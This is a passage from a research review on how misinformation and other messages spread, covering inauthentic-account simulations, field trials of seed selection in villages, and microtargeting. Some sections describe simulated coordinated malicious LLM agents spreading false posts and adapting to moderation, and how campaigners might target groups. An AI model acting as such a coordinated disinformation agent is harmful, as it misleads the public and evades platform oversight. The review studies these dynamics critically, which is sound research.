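Each message has a quality from 0 to 1, which stands for properties such as accuracy, and an appeal, which affects how likely people are to reshare it. People respond to appeal because they can't see quality directly. Inauthentic accounts post only messages of zero quality.

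Two settings describe the campaign. Infiltration, γ, is the probability that a given person follows a given inauthentic account. Deception, φ, controls how much more appealing the inauthentic messages are than everyone else's.

Lou and colleagues simulated 10,000 people and 1,000 inauthentic accounts on an artificial network with hubs. Average quality dropped sharply once infiltration passed about 1%. Beyond that point, quality was so low that more deceptive messages made little difference.

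An infiltration of 1% means that each person follows, on average, 1% of the inauthentic accounts. With 1,000 such accounts, the average person follows ten of them, and almost everybody follows at least one. Each person in this network follows only about three other people, so even at this supposedly low threshold, roughly three quarters of the accounts that a typical person follows are inauthentic.

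The 2019 version also exaggerates the effect of deception. Lou and colleagues set the appeal of an ordinary person's message equal to its quality, and a higher φ makes inauthentic messages more appealing and ordinary ones less appealing. Raising φ from 1 to 10 therefore cuts the average quality of people's own new messages from 1/3 to 1/12, before any inauthentic account posts.

Truong and colleagues removed this problem by drawing quality and appeal independently. They also replaced the artificial network with real follower links among about 10,000 Twitter accounts that had shared news in June 2017, including at least one link to a low-quality source. Simulated people now favour recent messages and messages shared by several accounts they follow. A new setting, flooding, lets inauthentic accounts share a message many times so that it looks popular.

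| | Lou and colleagues | Truong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10,000 | 10,006 |
| Inauthentic accounts | 1,000 | about 500 |
| Other people each person follows | 3 | about 180 |
| Inauthentic accounts each person follows at 1% infiltration | 10 | 5 |
| The same at 10% infiltration | 100 | 50 |

On the Twitter network, an infiltration of 10% cut average quality to less than half of its level without inauthentic accounts. Flooding at 64 times the normal volume, the highest level tested, cut it to just under 70% of that level, and maximum deception, which made every inauthentic message irresistible, cut it to about 70%. All three tactics together cut it to 30%. Truong and colleagues conclude that infiltration is the most harmful tactic. That ranking depends partly on the ranges they chose, because they tested flooding and deception at an infiltration of only 1%, and there is no common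 scale for comparing a 64-fold increase in volume with a 10% infiltration.

The simulation also shows that a researcher who can see only reshares would underestimate how much further inauthentic messages travel than ordinary ones. About ten times as many people saw a message as reshared it. A tenfold rise in reshares went with about a sixfold rise in views for inauthentic messages, but less than a fourfold rise for ordinary ones.

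### Targeting hubs

Campaigners might expect to do more damage by persuading hubs to follow their inauthentic accounts, and some have tried. Lou and colleagues tested this on a network of 1,000 people by making each person's chance of following an inauthentic account proportional to that person's number of followers. The average number of followers per inauthentic account stayed the same, so the test compares two ways of distributing those followers, much as influence maximisation compares hubs with random seeds.

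When infiltration was 1% or less, targeting hubs did slightly more harm than random targeting. The difference was larger when people mostly reshared and rarely posted anything new, but it nearly vanished at the rate of new posts that Lou and colleagues considered realistic. Above 1%, targeting hubs did less harm than random targeting.

This happens because feeds are limited in size. Once low-quality messages fill all 15 places in a hub's feed, another one can only replace a message that is just as bad. Meanwhile, many people with few followers don't follow any inauthentic accounts, and their feeds stay fairly clean.

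The 2024 version's results are consistent with this. At an infiltration of 10%, average quality on the Twitter network was significantly higher when inauthentic accounts targeted hubs than when they gained followers at random. At lower infiltrations, targeting made no significant difference.

In a separate experiment, Truong and colleagues changed only the shape of the network, and people always followed inauthentic accounts at random. They shuffled the Twitter links to remove the hubs, the clusters of like-minded users, or both. Networks that kept their hubs lost more quality to the inauthentic accounts, while clusters made no significant difference. This does not contradict the earlier result, because the two experiments varied different things.

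Crowded feeds explain this result too. On the Twitter network, accounts with many followers (hubs) also tend to follow many others, so good messages from ordinary people crowd each other out of the hubs' feeds. Inauthentic messages avoid this problem if their audience is spread evenly across the network, but they crowd each other out when the inauthentic accounts target hubs. A network with hubs can therefore be more fragile even though the hubs are poor targets.

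Truong and colleagues' conclusion that targeting tends to "backfire" holds only for a campaigner who wants to degrade the whole network. They also tried targeting liberal accounts, conservative accounts and habitual sharers of misinformation. Each approach reduced the average harm but left the targeted people worse off than random targeting did. A campaigner trying to mislead one ethnic group or one party's voters would count that as a success.

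Neither version tests an influence-maximisation algorithm. Both choose hubs by follower count, the simple rule that Kempe and colleagues had already found to waste seeds on overlapping audiences. An algorithm that accounted for full feeds might beat random targeting. Truong and colleagues leave for future work the question of which strategy is best for an attacker with limited resources.

Influential accounts matter more in simulations of blocking. *Digital cloning of online social networks for language-sensitive agent-based modeling* describes a simulation on a copy of a real network in which users were ranked by how many others they had passed a message to, and those at the top were blocked. Spread fell steeply as more accounts were blocked. This is compatible with the Indiana results, because blocking an account cuts every route through it, whereas gaining a well-connected follower adds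 messages to a feed that may already be full. But the ranking came from an earlier run of the same simulation, and a moderator facing a new rumour would not have that information.

### Attention and trust

Unlike the Indiana model, which measures only what people see, *Mass Manipulation in Simulated Social Networks* (Kainz, Sulik et al., 2026) simulates beliefs, in a population of 50 agents who gossip about one another's honesty. Each agent has a fixed honesty between 0 and 100%, the share of its statements that are sincere. One agent, the mass influencer, always lies, addresses larger audiences than the others, and tries to convince everybody that it is honest. Each lie by any agent has a 10% chance of being recognised as a lie.

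Every agent keeps a tally of how many honest statements, h, and dishonest statements, d, it thinks another agent has made. The other agent's reputation in its eyes is

(h + 1) / (h + d + 2).

An agent's trust in a stranger starts at 1/2 and would fall to 1/10 after eight apparent lies and no apparent truths. Agents give more weight to a message if they trust the speaker and if it fits what they already believe.

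Kainz and colleagues compared two ways for agents to choose a topic of conversation. In one, agents prefer to discuss whomever they already hear about most, which lets the influencer dominate the conversation. In the other, they choose at random. The researchers ran each version 100 times on each of three kinds of network: a small world of overlapping local groups, a sparse network of rings and chains, and a dense network in which anybody may talk to anybody.

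When agents stuck to familiar topics, the influencer often achieved a reputation above 0.95 in the small world, although it never made a sincere statement. An equally dishonest agent without the influencer's strategy typically ended near 0.4. In the dense network, the influencer's reputation was usually between 0.5 and 0.95. In the rings, it was either extremely high or below 0.2, depending on whether the influencer had direct contact with most of the agents.

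With random topics, the influencer's reputation fell to about 0.1 in the small-world and dense networks and about 0.2 in the rings. It remained roughly as central as before, and agents still heard from it. But they had learned enough about one another to judge what it told them, so it could no longer make them believe it was honest.

In the small world, the influencer's average reputation fell even when only a quarter of the agents chose topics at random. Those agents judged the influencer most accurately, but the other agents' judgments also improved. The effect was weaker in the dense network and hard to detect in the rings.

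This result does not prove that people can protect themselves by reading about more subjects. In the model, lies always leave evidence, so an agent who hears enough of them will eventually notice. A forged document or a false medical claim may leave none. The agents also have no political loyalties and face only one liar. Kainz and colleagues describe the result as a conceptual mechanism rather than a prediction, and note that real attempts to broaden people's attention can backfire when the topics are morally charged.

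### Agents that write their own posts

In all of these models, the programmer decides in advance how agents behave. Newer simulations use a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to determine much of this behaviour, such as what an agent posts, shares or ignores based on its feed.

In *When Autonomy Goes Rogue*, Ren, Xie and colleagues (2025) simulated a platform with 900 benign agents and 100 malicious ones that worked together to spread false posts. The malicious agents either received tasks from a leader or coordinated by observing each other. Over ten runs of each arrangement, the leaderless group drew more likes, reposts and approving comments from benign agents. Ren and colleagues attribute this to its more varied behaviour.

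They also varied the size of the group while holding its total activity constant. A single, very active malicious agent reduced the spread of misinformation, whereas groups of more than ten increased it. Each additional agent contributed less as the group grew, similar to the diminishing returns seen in seeding. However, the experiment does not test the choice of seeds, because every pair of agents had the same 10% chance of being connected, so the network had no real hubs.

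Ren and colleagues' results are more encouraging than their conclusion that traditional countermeasures fail because the agents adapt. Halfway through the simulation they put a warning on every malicious post, and this slowed the spread more than any other measure, even though the agents changed their behaviour in response. The test was easier than real moderation, since no platform can label every false post without error. Banning accounts that an AI detector had flagged also helped, though less, and the detector's accuracy fell from about 95% to 91% over the run.

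A smaller simulation suggests that better coordination does not necessarily broaden a campaign's audience. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) had ten agents promote a political candidate and a hashtag to 40 ordinary agents, half of which already leaned towards the campaign's side. The campaign agents knew only their goal in the first setting, also knew their teammates in the second, and also held regular group discussions in the third. The average cascade grew from 3.84 posts in the first setting to 4.26 in the second and 4.56 in the third.

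That is an increase of 19% from the least to the most organised campaign. Some of it may be campaign agents sharing each other's posts, which they shared much more than anyone else's. Ordinary agents did reshare the campaign more often (1.19 times per post, compared with 0.75), but the diversity of the audience did not change. Sympathetic agents took up the hashtag quickly, while opponents needed many more exposures. Orlando and colleagues point out that using a hashtag doesn't mean agreeing with it. With only three runs per setting, even the 19% is a rough figure.

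### How much weight a simulation can bear

Language-model agents sound more like people than rule-based agents do, but their behaviour can depend on details that should not matter. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents play a repeated game in which each could cooperate or cheat. The researchers described the same personality in either a paragraph or a bulleted list. Changing the format altered the cooperation rate by 76 percentage points with GPT-5.2, but by about one point with DeepSeek-V3.2.

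Ye and colleagues also simulated 100 agents discussing AI regulation on a network with hubs. Agents interacted mostly with their own side whichever camp occupied the hubs, but the share of these interactions ranged from 69% when opponents of regulation occupied them to 76% when supporters did. Researchers can therefore be somewhat confident that echo chambers formed in this simulation, but much less confident about how strong they were. The agents' opinions were fixed, so the simulation could not measure persuasion.

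Few researchers check their simulations this carefully. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling*, reviewed how others had validated such simulations and found that some had asked a language model whether its own behaviour was believable. Researchers simulating social media tended to check whether posts looked real, even when they were studying how a platform's design affects its users. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) calls this a "validation crisis" and proposes comparing what simulated users do with what the real ones did. Misinformation is particularly difficult to simulate. According to *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure* (2026), the effect of repeating a claim to simulated users depends on which language model plays them, and such agents have trouble reproducing toxic behaviour.

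A good match with real data can be weak evidence, even for a simple model. Lou and colleagues note that some studies find false and accurate news equally popular, while another finds that false news spreads further. Their model reproduces the first pattern when infiltration and deception are low and the second when they are higher. Since the model can fit either pattern, the fit doesn't establish how much infiltration real platforms have. Some of the same researchers had earlier published an explanation of the first pattern that involved no inauthentic accounts, and retracted it after finding an error in their analysis.

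Simulations are useful for identifying mechanisms and comparing strategies under stated assumptions. The finding that heavy targeting of hubs wastes messages deserves some confidence because it held with a new network, a new rule for resharing and a sixtyfold increase in the number of people each user follows. It might not hold on platforms that fill feeds with recommended posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, because Truong and colleagues don't model these recommendations.

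The sizes of the effects are much less transferable to real platforms. An infiltration of 1% fills most of a person's follow list in the 2019 version but under 3% of it in the 2024 version, so neither number can serve as a danger level. It is even harder to infer changes in people's attitudes from changes in their feeds. Even *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, which warns that coordinated AI accounts could do serious damage, acknowledges that field experiments have found small changes in attitudes or none.

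## Field experiments on choosing seeds

Field experiments test whether real people pass things on the way models and simulations assume. In a typical trial, researchers randomly assign whole villages or apartment buildings to different ways of choosing seeds, offer the seeds the same thing everywhere, and later count how many residents take it up. Seeds chosen with some knowledge of who knows whom have usually led to more uptake than random seeds, but the gains have been modest, and chance could explain several of them.

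Most of these trials tested shortcuts that need no map of the network. Only one, in Malawi, chose seeds as influence-maximisation algorithms do, by applying models of spread to a mapped network. That trial had no comparison villages with randomly chosen seeds.

### Friendship nomination

Seeding a random friend of a random person is called friendship-nomination targeting. It relies on the friendship paradox, which is that people's friends have, on average, more friends than they do. Popular people are on many people's lists of friends, so picking a name from a random person's list is more likely to find a popular person than picking from the whole population.

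Suppose one person, the hub, is friends with four others who don't know each other. These five people have 1.6 friends each on average. If one of the five is picked at random and asked to nominate a friend as the seed, four times out of five that person will name the hub, who has four friends. Otherwise the hub is picked and names somebody with one friend. Seeds chosen by nomination therefore have 3.4 friends on average.

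If friendships are mutual and everybody has at least one, nominated seeds have at least as many friends on average as random people. When the expected number of friends of each person's nominee is summed over everybody, a friendship between people with a and b friends contributes a/b + b/a. The same friendship contributes 2 to the total number of friends that people have themselves, and a/b + b/a is never less than 2. It equals 2 exactly when a = b, so nomination gains nothing in a network where everybody has the same number of friends.

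### Vitamins and chlorine in 32 villages

The first field trial of friendship nomination took place in Honduras in 2012. In *Social network targeting to maximise population behaviour change*, Kim, Hwong and colleagues (2015) mapped the networks of 32 villages by asking 5,773 residents to identify their spouses, siblings and friends from photographs. They then introduced two products, multivitamins and chlorine for purifying water, by giving them to 5% of the residents in each village. For each product, they used random residents as seeds in nine villages, nominated friends in another nine, and the residents most often named as contacts (the hubs) in a further nine.

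Each seed received the product, instructions, and four tickets to give to people in other households. Anyone who redeemed a ticket at a local shop got the product and four more tickets. The tickets let the researchers trace the product for two steps beyond the seeds without relying on anyone's memory.

Villagers redeemed 74.3% of the multivitamin tickets where the seeds were nominated friends, 66.2% where they were chosen at random, and 61.0% where they were hubs. The hubs did worse than random seeds even though 2.2 times as many people named them as a contact. For chlorine, neither nominated friends nor hubs did significantly better than random seeds.

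Kim and colleagues reported a 95% confidence interval of 6.9% to 17.9% for the 12% gain, which Chin and colleagues consider too narrow. The calculation assumes that people in the same village act independently, but the trial was designed to find out how much they influence each other. The researchers assigned seeding methods to villages, so the effective sample may be as small as 32 villages instead of thousands of people. Chance also made the methods harder to compare, because in three of the eight villages that had nominated seeds for one product and random seeds for the other, the random seeds were better connected.

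### Asking who the gossips are

Another shortcut is to ask people who would be good at spreading news. Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues (2019), in *Using Gossips to Spread Information*, tested this in two trials in India. In the first, they told three or five households in each of 213 villages about a free raffle for cash and mobile phones. Anyone could enter by calling a number, and one person's entry didn't reduce another's chances, so nobody had a reason to keep the news secret. The seeds were randomly chosen households in a third of the villages, respected elders in another third, and people nominated as good spreaders ("gossips") in the rest.

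The raffle received an average of 8.1 calls per village where the seeds were chosen at random, 6.9 where they were elders and 11.7 where they were gossips. If the choice of seeds had no effect, a difference at least as large as the one between gossips and random seeds would still arise about one time in five (p = 0.19). The number of calls varied greatly between villages, with a median of only three and dozens from a few villages.

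The evidence is stronger in a second comparison, which also uses villages where a random or elder seed happened to be a gossip. Villages with at least one gossip among the seeds made 65% more calls than those with none (p = 0.04). Banerjee and colleagues left out one village, with 106 calls, because a seed there had made posters, which brought in about nine times as many calls as the average gossip village made. That seed was a nominated gossip in a village assigned to random seeding.

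The second trial, by Banerjee and colleagues, used a more important message. They recruited six seeds per village to remind others about monthly vaccination camps in 521 villages in the state of Haryana, where childhood immunisation rates were low. The seeds received a text and a phone call each month for a year. In some villages they were randomly chosen heads of household. In others, 17 random households had named them as good at spreading news, as trusted, or as both.

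In villages with random seeds, an average of 18.1 children received a vaccine at each camp. The average was 4.9 higher in villages with gossips as seeds, an increase of 27%, although the paper's abstract gives 22%. This result is at the edge of conventional significance (p = 0.05). Villages with trusted people as seeds averaged 1.8 more children per camp than those with random seeds, and villages with trusted gossips averaged 2.4 more, but these estimates are too uncertain to distinguish from either zero or the gossips' result. There was no sign that choosing trusted people as seeds helped, even for a decision about a child's health.

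It may seem odd that villagers could identify good seeds. In related research in the state where the raffle took place, 47% of people could not even guess whether two others in their village were linked. Banerjee and colleagues offer an explanation that requires no knowledge of links. Let w be a matrix whose entry w_ij is the probability that person i passes a piece of news to person j in one round of conversation. If people discuss each item for T rounds, the expected number of times that j hears news originating with i is the entry for i and j in

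w + w² + … + w^T.

Adding up i's row gives the total number of times anyone hears i's news, which Banerjee and colleagues call i's diffusion centrality. A listener, j, sees only one column, by counting how often news about each person arrives. They prove that, if news spreads easily enough, every listener's ranking of people by these counts approaches the ranking by diffusion centrality as T grows. A villager could therefore learn who spreads news well by noticing who is mentioned most often.

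Centrality can't be the whole explanation. The researchers mapped the social networks of the raffle villages that had random seeds. Gossips still seemed to produce extra calls after the researchers accounted for diffusion centrality, though the estimate was less precise. Villagers may also know who is talkative or who commands attention, which a map of the network doesn't record.

### Seeding for reinforcement

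Complex contagion would require seeds to be close together, which neither shortcut deliberately arranges. In *Algorithms for seeding social networks*, Alexander, Forastiere and colleagues (2022) tested a method that places them this way in 50 residential buildings in Mumbai, home to 2,491 female heads of household. The product was iron-fortified salt, intended to prevent anaemia. In 30 of the buildings, the researchers approached 20% of the households, choosing random women, nominated friends of random women, or pairs of a random woman and one of her friends. The other buildings received nothing. The table gives the percentage of all households in each group that took up the salt, by two measures.

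| Seeds | Redeemed a coupon | Reported buying the salt |
|---|---|---|
| Nominated friends | 13.6 | 21.1 |
| Pairs of friends | 11.2 | 21.7 |
| Random women | 9.1 | 12.7 |
| None | 0 | 6.7 |

Both methods outperformed random seeding on both measures, but the difference was statistically significant only for nominated friends on coupons and for pairs on purchases. The purchase difference for pairs was no longer significant after Alexander and colleagues adjusted for the women's characteristics and the structure of the network.

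Using nominated friends as seeds raised coupon use by 13.6 percentage points, but the seeds themselves accounted for 11.9 of those points, so well-connected women may simply have been keener on the salt. In the buildings with pairs, women whom the researchers had not approached accounted for about half of the coupon use.

Reinforcement might explain the difference. Having one approached friend raised an unapproached woman's probability of redeeming a coupon by 1.3 percentage points. Having two raised it by 3.7 points if they didn't know each other and by 6.8 if they did. However, the standard errors of the last two estimates are about half the size of the estimates, so the ordering could be due to chance.

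The trial in Malawi compared theories of spread more directly. Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues (2021), in *Can Network Theory-Based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?*, mapped the networks of 200 villages and trained a few farmers in each as seeds for a new agricultural technique. In two groups of villages, the researchers chose seeds using network models. One model assumed that farmers need a single contact to learn from, and the other that they need several. In the third group, the researchers chose seeds by where farmers lived, as a cheap substitute for network data. In the fourth, a government agricultural adviser chose the seeds.

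Beaman and colleagues concluded that most farmers needed to learn from more than one person before adopting the technique, and that seeding based on network theory could outperform the usual approach of relying on the adviser. This is the best field evidence for influence maximisation proper. But advisers don't choose farmers at random, so outperforming their choices doesn't show that the models would outperform random seeding. Chin and colleagues add that the data can't be reanalysed to find out, because each method would always have picked the same seeds in a given village.

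Lee, Lazer and Riedl (2025), in *Complex Contagion in Viral Marketing*, tested across a whole country whether messages from two friends reinforce each other. They randomly varied whether one or two of a person's friends were encouraged to share a mobile data coupon. The independent cascade model, the most widely used model of spread, assumes that each friend's influence is independent, so if one friend persuades somebody with probability p, two friends do so with probability 2p − p², which is less than twice as much. The experiment found instead that messages from two friends strengthened each other, even for such an ordinary offer, and that the effect depended on how embedded people were in a shared social network.

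### A larger trial in 176 villages

The largest of the village trials also took place in western Honduras. Shakya, Stafford and colleagues published its design in advance in *Exploiting social influence to magnify population-level behaviour change* (2017). *Induction of social contagion for diverse outcomes in structured experiments* (Airoldi and Christakis, 2024) reported the results for 24,702 people in 176 villages.

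Community health workers visited chosen households every month for 22 months to give advice on pregnancy, birth and the care of young children. The researchers chose the households either at random or by friendship nomination, and varied the share chosen (0, 5, 10, 20, 30, 50, 75 or 100%). They measured 117 outcomes for everyone who took part, including people whose households the health workers never visited. The outcomes covered knowledge, such as whether people knew to treat diarrhoea with zinc, as well as attitudes and practices.

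Friendship nomination was more efficient than random choice for 34 of the 117 outcomes, and reduced the share of households needed by an average of 7.4 percentage points. For instance, a programme had to target 39% of households chosen at random, but only 32% chosen by nomination, to match the share of people in fully treated villages who thought a father should accompany the mother to prenatal care. The average village in the trial had about 57 participating households, so the average reduction was about four households.

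Some chosen households did not receive all 22 visits. When Airoldi and Christakis counted only households that received at least 15, nomination was more efficient for 93 outcomes, but the average saving fell to 2.89%, or fewer than two households per village.

| Outcomes | Number where nomination did better, as planned | Average saving | Number where nomination did better, as delivered | Average saving |
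|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 117 | 34 | 7.4% | 93 | 2.89% |
| 68 on knowledge | 20 | 7.70% | 54 | 3.14% |
| 44 on practices | 13 | 6.96% | 34 | 2.64% |
| 33 that changed in visited households | 12 | 12.31% | 27 | 5.04% |

These averages cover only the outcomes where nomination did better, so they make the method look more effective than it was overall. Airoldi and Christakis also give a figure that avoids most of this selection. Across 113 outcomes, nomination reduced by 1.47% the share of households needed to produce the same result among people who received no visits, which is less than one household in an average village. They note that the benefit was larger when the programme targeted only a small share of households, as most seeding campaigns would.

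Fully treated villages are also a problematic standard to match. The visits clearly affected only 33 of the 117 outcomes in the households that received them. For the other 84, the full treatment had little detectable effect, so a programme could easily match those villages. The last row of the table is therefore the most informative, and it shows a larger saving than the others.

Airoldi and Christakis conclude that knowledge spread more readily than practices. The table shows little difference between knowledge and practices in how much nomination helped, since it did better for about 30% of the outcomes of each kind as planned and just under 80% as delivered. But practices responded more strongly than knowledge when the programme targeted a larger share of households, as one would expect if people need several examples before they change what they do. Nomination also helped slightly more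 with outcomes that were easier to change (a correlation of 0.20).

The visits had a significant effect on 11 of the 44 practices among direct contacts of visited households, and on 10 among people at least two links away. These effects are better evidence of a cascade than the totals in the earlier trials, which often included the seeds' own behaviour.

### Reanalysing experiments that used random seeds

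Chin and colleagues developed a way to compare seeding methods using experiments that weren't designed for the purpose. Random seeding sometimes picks a set of people that friendship nomination could also have picked. If nomination was three times as likely as random seeding to pick the set used in a village, that village gets a weight of three in the estimate of how nomination would have performed. Villages with sets that nomination could never have picked get no weight.

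They first applied the method to an experiment in China in which researchers promoted crop insurance to farmers in 150 villages, where about 45% of households bought it. They estimated that friendship nomination would have reduced purchases by 4.4 percentage points. In the second experiment, researchers recruited students in 28 American schools to take a public stand against bullying. Nomination would have increased recorded conflicts by about 10 per 100 students, from an average of about 15.

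Neither result is conclusive. A test suited to small samples gave p-values of 0.10 for insurance and 0.08 for conflict. Nomination could never have picked the seeds used in 67 of the Chinese villages, and the rest were weighted so unequally that the estimate was only about as precise as one from 28 villages. The schools' results on two other measures, including whether students wore wristbands against conflict, tended to favour nomination. Still, both settings had seemed promising for nomination, and Chin and colleagues' simulations on the Chinese networks had predicted it would help.

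Besides the difficulty of winning over popular people, they suggest two reasons why people who appear well connected in a survey might be no better than others at spreading a behaviour. The survey may record the wrong relationships, because a farmer's friends need not be the people whose financial advice she takes. Being named by many people may also help less when a seed has to go and tell others about the behaviour than when others copy what they see the seed do.

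### Using a few more random seeds

The eight-person example showed that extra random seeds can make up for not knowing who links to whom. Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi (2018) proved in *Just a Few Seeds More* that, for some common models of spread on large random networks, a slightly larger set of random seeds reaches more people than the best possible smaller set.

The argument works because many networks have a large connected core. Suppose half the population belongs to a core in which a message that reaches anyone will reach nearly everyone. A random seed misses the core half the time, but five random seeds all miss it only about 3% of the time, and eight about 0.4%. Once one seed is in the core, the others add little, so a perfect map of the network could do little more than remove that small risk.

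The village trials don't clearly meet the conditions for this argument. According to Banerjee and colleagues, one contact must be enough to persuade somebody, the network must be dense enough for a message to travel throughout the core, people must keep talking about it for long enough, and the number of seeds must keep growing. The researchers doubt that people discuss vaccination for long, and they found no significant difference between three and five seeds in the raffle.

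Banerjee and colleagues also present evidence from text messages in Haryana. In some villages, a third or two thirds of the families who had already attended a camp (about 34 or 68 families) received vaccination reminders. Reminding either number of families did not significantly increase vaccinations, whereas using six gossips as seeds apparently did. They see this as evidence against the idea that the position of seeds stops mattering once there are enough of them.

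However, it isn't a fair test of a few extra seeds, because the families received a text about their own child's next vaccine, while the gossips had agreed in person to spread the word and received a phone call as well as a text every month. A better test would recruit eight or ten random people in the same way as the six gossips.

The larger Honduran trial comes closer to such a test. It measures efficiency as the extra share of households needed when they are chosen at random to match the results of nomination. For the outcomes where nomination did better, this was under two households per village, counting actual visits. That is consistent with Akbarpour and colleagues' argument, at least where adding a seed takes little effort, as with one more recipient of an online message but not with a household that needs 22 visits.

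### Networks where hubs are poor seeds

Hubs were disappointing seeds in the first Honduran trial. To explain this, Hsiao and Christakis (2026) argue in *The Influence “Paradox”* that seeding hubs works worse when hubs hold a larger share of all ties, especially for behaviour that people adopt only after reinforcement. If most ties lead to a few hubs, the hubs' followers have few ties to each other, so a follower may hear about a new behaviour from a hub but from nobody else.

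The paper first revisits a 1999 simulation that public-health researchers have often cited in support of seeding popular people. The simulated network had 100 people with an average of seven ties each, and people adopted a behaviour once 15% of their contacts had. When the seeds were the 10% of people with the most ties, everybody eventually adopted it. But the simulation distributed ties at random. When Hsiao and Christakis kept the number of people and ties the same but concentrated the ties on a few hubs, adoption reached only slightly over 50%. The shape of the network mattered much less when the seeds were random.

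In the second part, they reanalysed the villages from the first Honduran trial that had hubs as seeds, nine villages for each product. They treated chlorine as the behaviour that needed more reinforcement, partly because fewer people adopted it. Where their measure of concentration was higher, fewer villagers took up chlorine, and hubs had a smaller advantage over random seeds. For multivitamins, the relationship was slightly positive, mainly because of a single village.

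Nine villages per product is a weak basis for a claim about network structure, because villages differ in many other ways. Chlorine may also have been less popular for reasons unrelated to reinforcement, such as its taste. The individual-level analysis includes over 1,200 people, but network structure varies only between villages, so the larger sample adds little information about its effect.

Hsiao and Christakis measured concentration by fitting each village's network to a formula in which the share of people with x ties is proportional to x^−α, and they interpreted a larger α as more concentration. Ordinarily, a larger α means less concentration, because hubs become scarcer as α rises. People with 100 ties are 100 times rarer than people with 10 when α is 2, and 1,000 times rarer when α is 3. Unless Hsiao and Christakis adjusted their estimates in a way the paper doesn't describe, the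 chlorine result may be the opposite of what they reported.

The third part, a larger set of simulations, avoids this problem because it directly sets how strongly new ties favour people who already have many. Hsiao and Christakis varied this setting and the share of contacts needed for adoption. In their regression, increasing concentration by one unit changes the advantage of hubs over random seeds by

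0.183 − 1.491 × threshold.

Concentration has no effect on hubs' advantage over random seeds when the threshold is about 12%. Below that, concentration increases this advantage. At a threshold of 20%, each unit of concentration reduces it by about 11 percentage points. The turning point makes sense because people have seven contacts on average, so one contact is about 14% of them. Concentration therefore increases hubs' advantage roughly when one contact is enough to meet a person's threshold, and reduces it when more are needed.

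The simulations also suggest why hubs can be poor seeds. As ties became more concentrated, hubs were less likely to be linked to each other, and the behaviour spread widely from them but stalled for lack of reinforcement. In the Indiana University simulations, hubs were instead poor targets because their feeds filled up. Follower counts alone are not enough to tell which of these problems, if either, a hub has.

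### A voting message to 61 million people

The best-known experiment on social influence online, run on the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, did not involve choosing seeds. Facebook showed nearly all its adult American users a message encouraging them to vote, with a button to say they had voted and pictures of friends who had already clicked it. One small group saw the message without the pictures, and another saw no message. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond et al., 2012) compared the groups using public voting records.

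The message with friends' pictures raised turnout by about 0.4 percentage points compared with no message, while the version without pictures had no detectable effect. Bond and colleagues estimate that the messages produced about 60,000 votes directly and another 280,000 through the recipients' friends, in total about one extra vote for every 180 users in the experiment. Nearly all the influence on others passed between close friends, who were more likely to know each other in person.

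Social influence can multiply the effect of an online message several times. But the very small effect per person added up to 340,000 votes because the platform could show the message to almost everyone. A campaign with a few hundred well-chosen seeds would start with a far smaller audience. A hub's follower count may also be a poor guide to how many people the hub can influence to vote if most of its followers are strangers.

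### From true messages in villages to false ones online

These trials spread true information or real offers, mostly face to face and through people with no reason to deceive their neighbours. Elwert (2015), commenting on the first Honduran trial, argued that research on how practical health skills pass between people must be done in real offline settings. By the same reasoning, these results may not reliably predict how a false claim spreads on an online platform.

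Some differences would make false messages easier to seed. Sharing a post takes a click, whereas treating water or attending a vaccination camp takes repeated effort, so a rumour may need less reinforcement to spread, though not necessarily to be believed. On platforms that show who follows whom, a campaigner could find well-connected people without interviewing anybody. In Haryana, people nominated as trustworthy spread a message no better than people nominated as gossips, which suggests that a campaigner might not need a community's most respected members. However, a real government programme backed the vaccination message, so the seeds didn't have to convince people on their own authority.

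Inauthentic accounts might also simulate reinforcement by repeating the same claim from several apparent sources. It is unclear how well this would work, because the reinforcement in the Mumbai and mobile-data experiments came from people's actual friends, and the influence on Facebook came almost entirely from close friends.

Recruiting real people to spread misinformation would be harder than recruiting them for a public health campaign. About 17% of the nominated gossips in Haryana refused to help with a vaccination campaign, and more would probably refuse to spread something they suspected was false, since their neighbours would know whom to blame. A campaigner could avoid some refusals by deceiving the seeds as well, but would first have to convince them that the claim was true. The trials also had no organised opponents, while a false claim online may be rebutted or removed before a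 second or third friend repeats it.

In the 2017 version of their paper, Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues warn that people's ability to name good spreaders may not extend from communities of about a thousand to networks of hundreds of thousands or millions. They also note that entering the raffle required no trust in whoever passed on the news, so the raffle results might not apply to messages that people act on only if they trust the source.

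Choosing seeds matters most when each one is expensive and there is no way to reach everyone at once, as with a health worker making monthly visits in Honduras. Online, a campaigner can often buy advertising or post from many accounts, and may gain more from that than from finding better seeds, as the villager with the posters did.

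## Experiments on whether targeted messages change beliefs

A message changes what somebody does only if that person comes across it (exposure), takes it in (attention), accepts what it says (belief) and acts on the new belief (behaviour). Influence-maximisation algorithms are designed to increase exposure. Some people drop out at each later step, so a large increase in exposure can produce only a small change in belief.

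Suppose a campaigner wants to mislead a town of 100,000 voters, and better seeds would raise the message's reach from 10,000 people to 15,000. Half of the people reached read the message, 4% of readers come to believe it, and a quarter of believers vote differently. All of these figures are invented for illustration.

| | Random seeds | Better seeds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Come across the message | 10,000 | 15,000 | 5,000 |
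| Read it | 5,000 | 7,500 | 2,500 |
| Come to believe it | 200 | 300 | 100 |
| Vote differently | 50 | 75 | 25 |

Reaching 5,000 more people produces 100 more believers, or 0.1% of the town, and 25 changed votes. That could decide a very close local election, but it requires a 50% gain in reach, which is more than most seeding trials achieved. Persuading 6% of readers instead of 4% would add the same number of believers, because the rates multiply.

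The example also assumes that the extra people are as attentive as the rest. If only a quarter of them read the message, the better seeds add 50 believers instead of 100. The gain could be larger if the message comes from close friends, who had most of the influence in the Facebook voting experiment. Persuasion experiments help to estimate the later rates, though most deliver the message directly rather than through friends.

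### Choosing a message for each person

Microtargeting means using data about a person to choose or write a message for them. It aims to persuade a larger share of readers, and it works only if people who differ in the trait used for targeting, such as age, respond differently to the same messages. Suppose one advertisement shifts younger voters' opinions by 5 points and older voters' by 1, while another shifts them by 2 and 4. If the two groups are equally large, showing everybody either advertisement shifts opinion by 3 points on average. Showing each group the advertisement that shifts its opinions more raises the average to 4.5.

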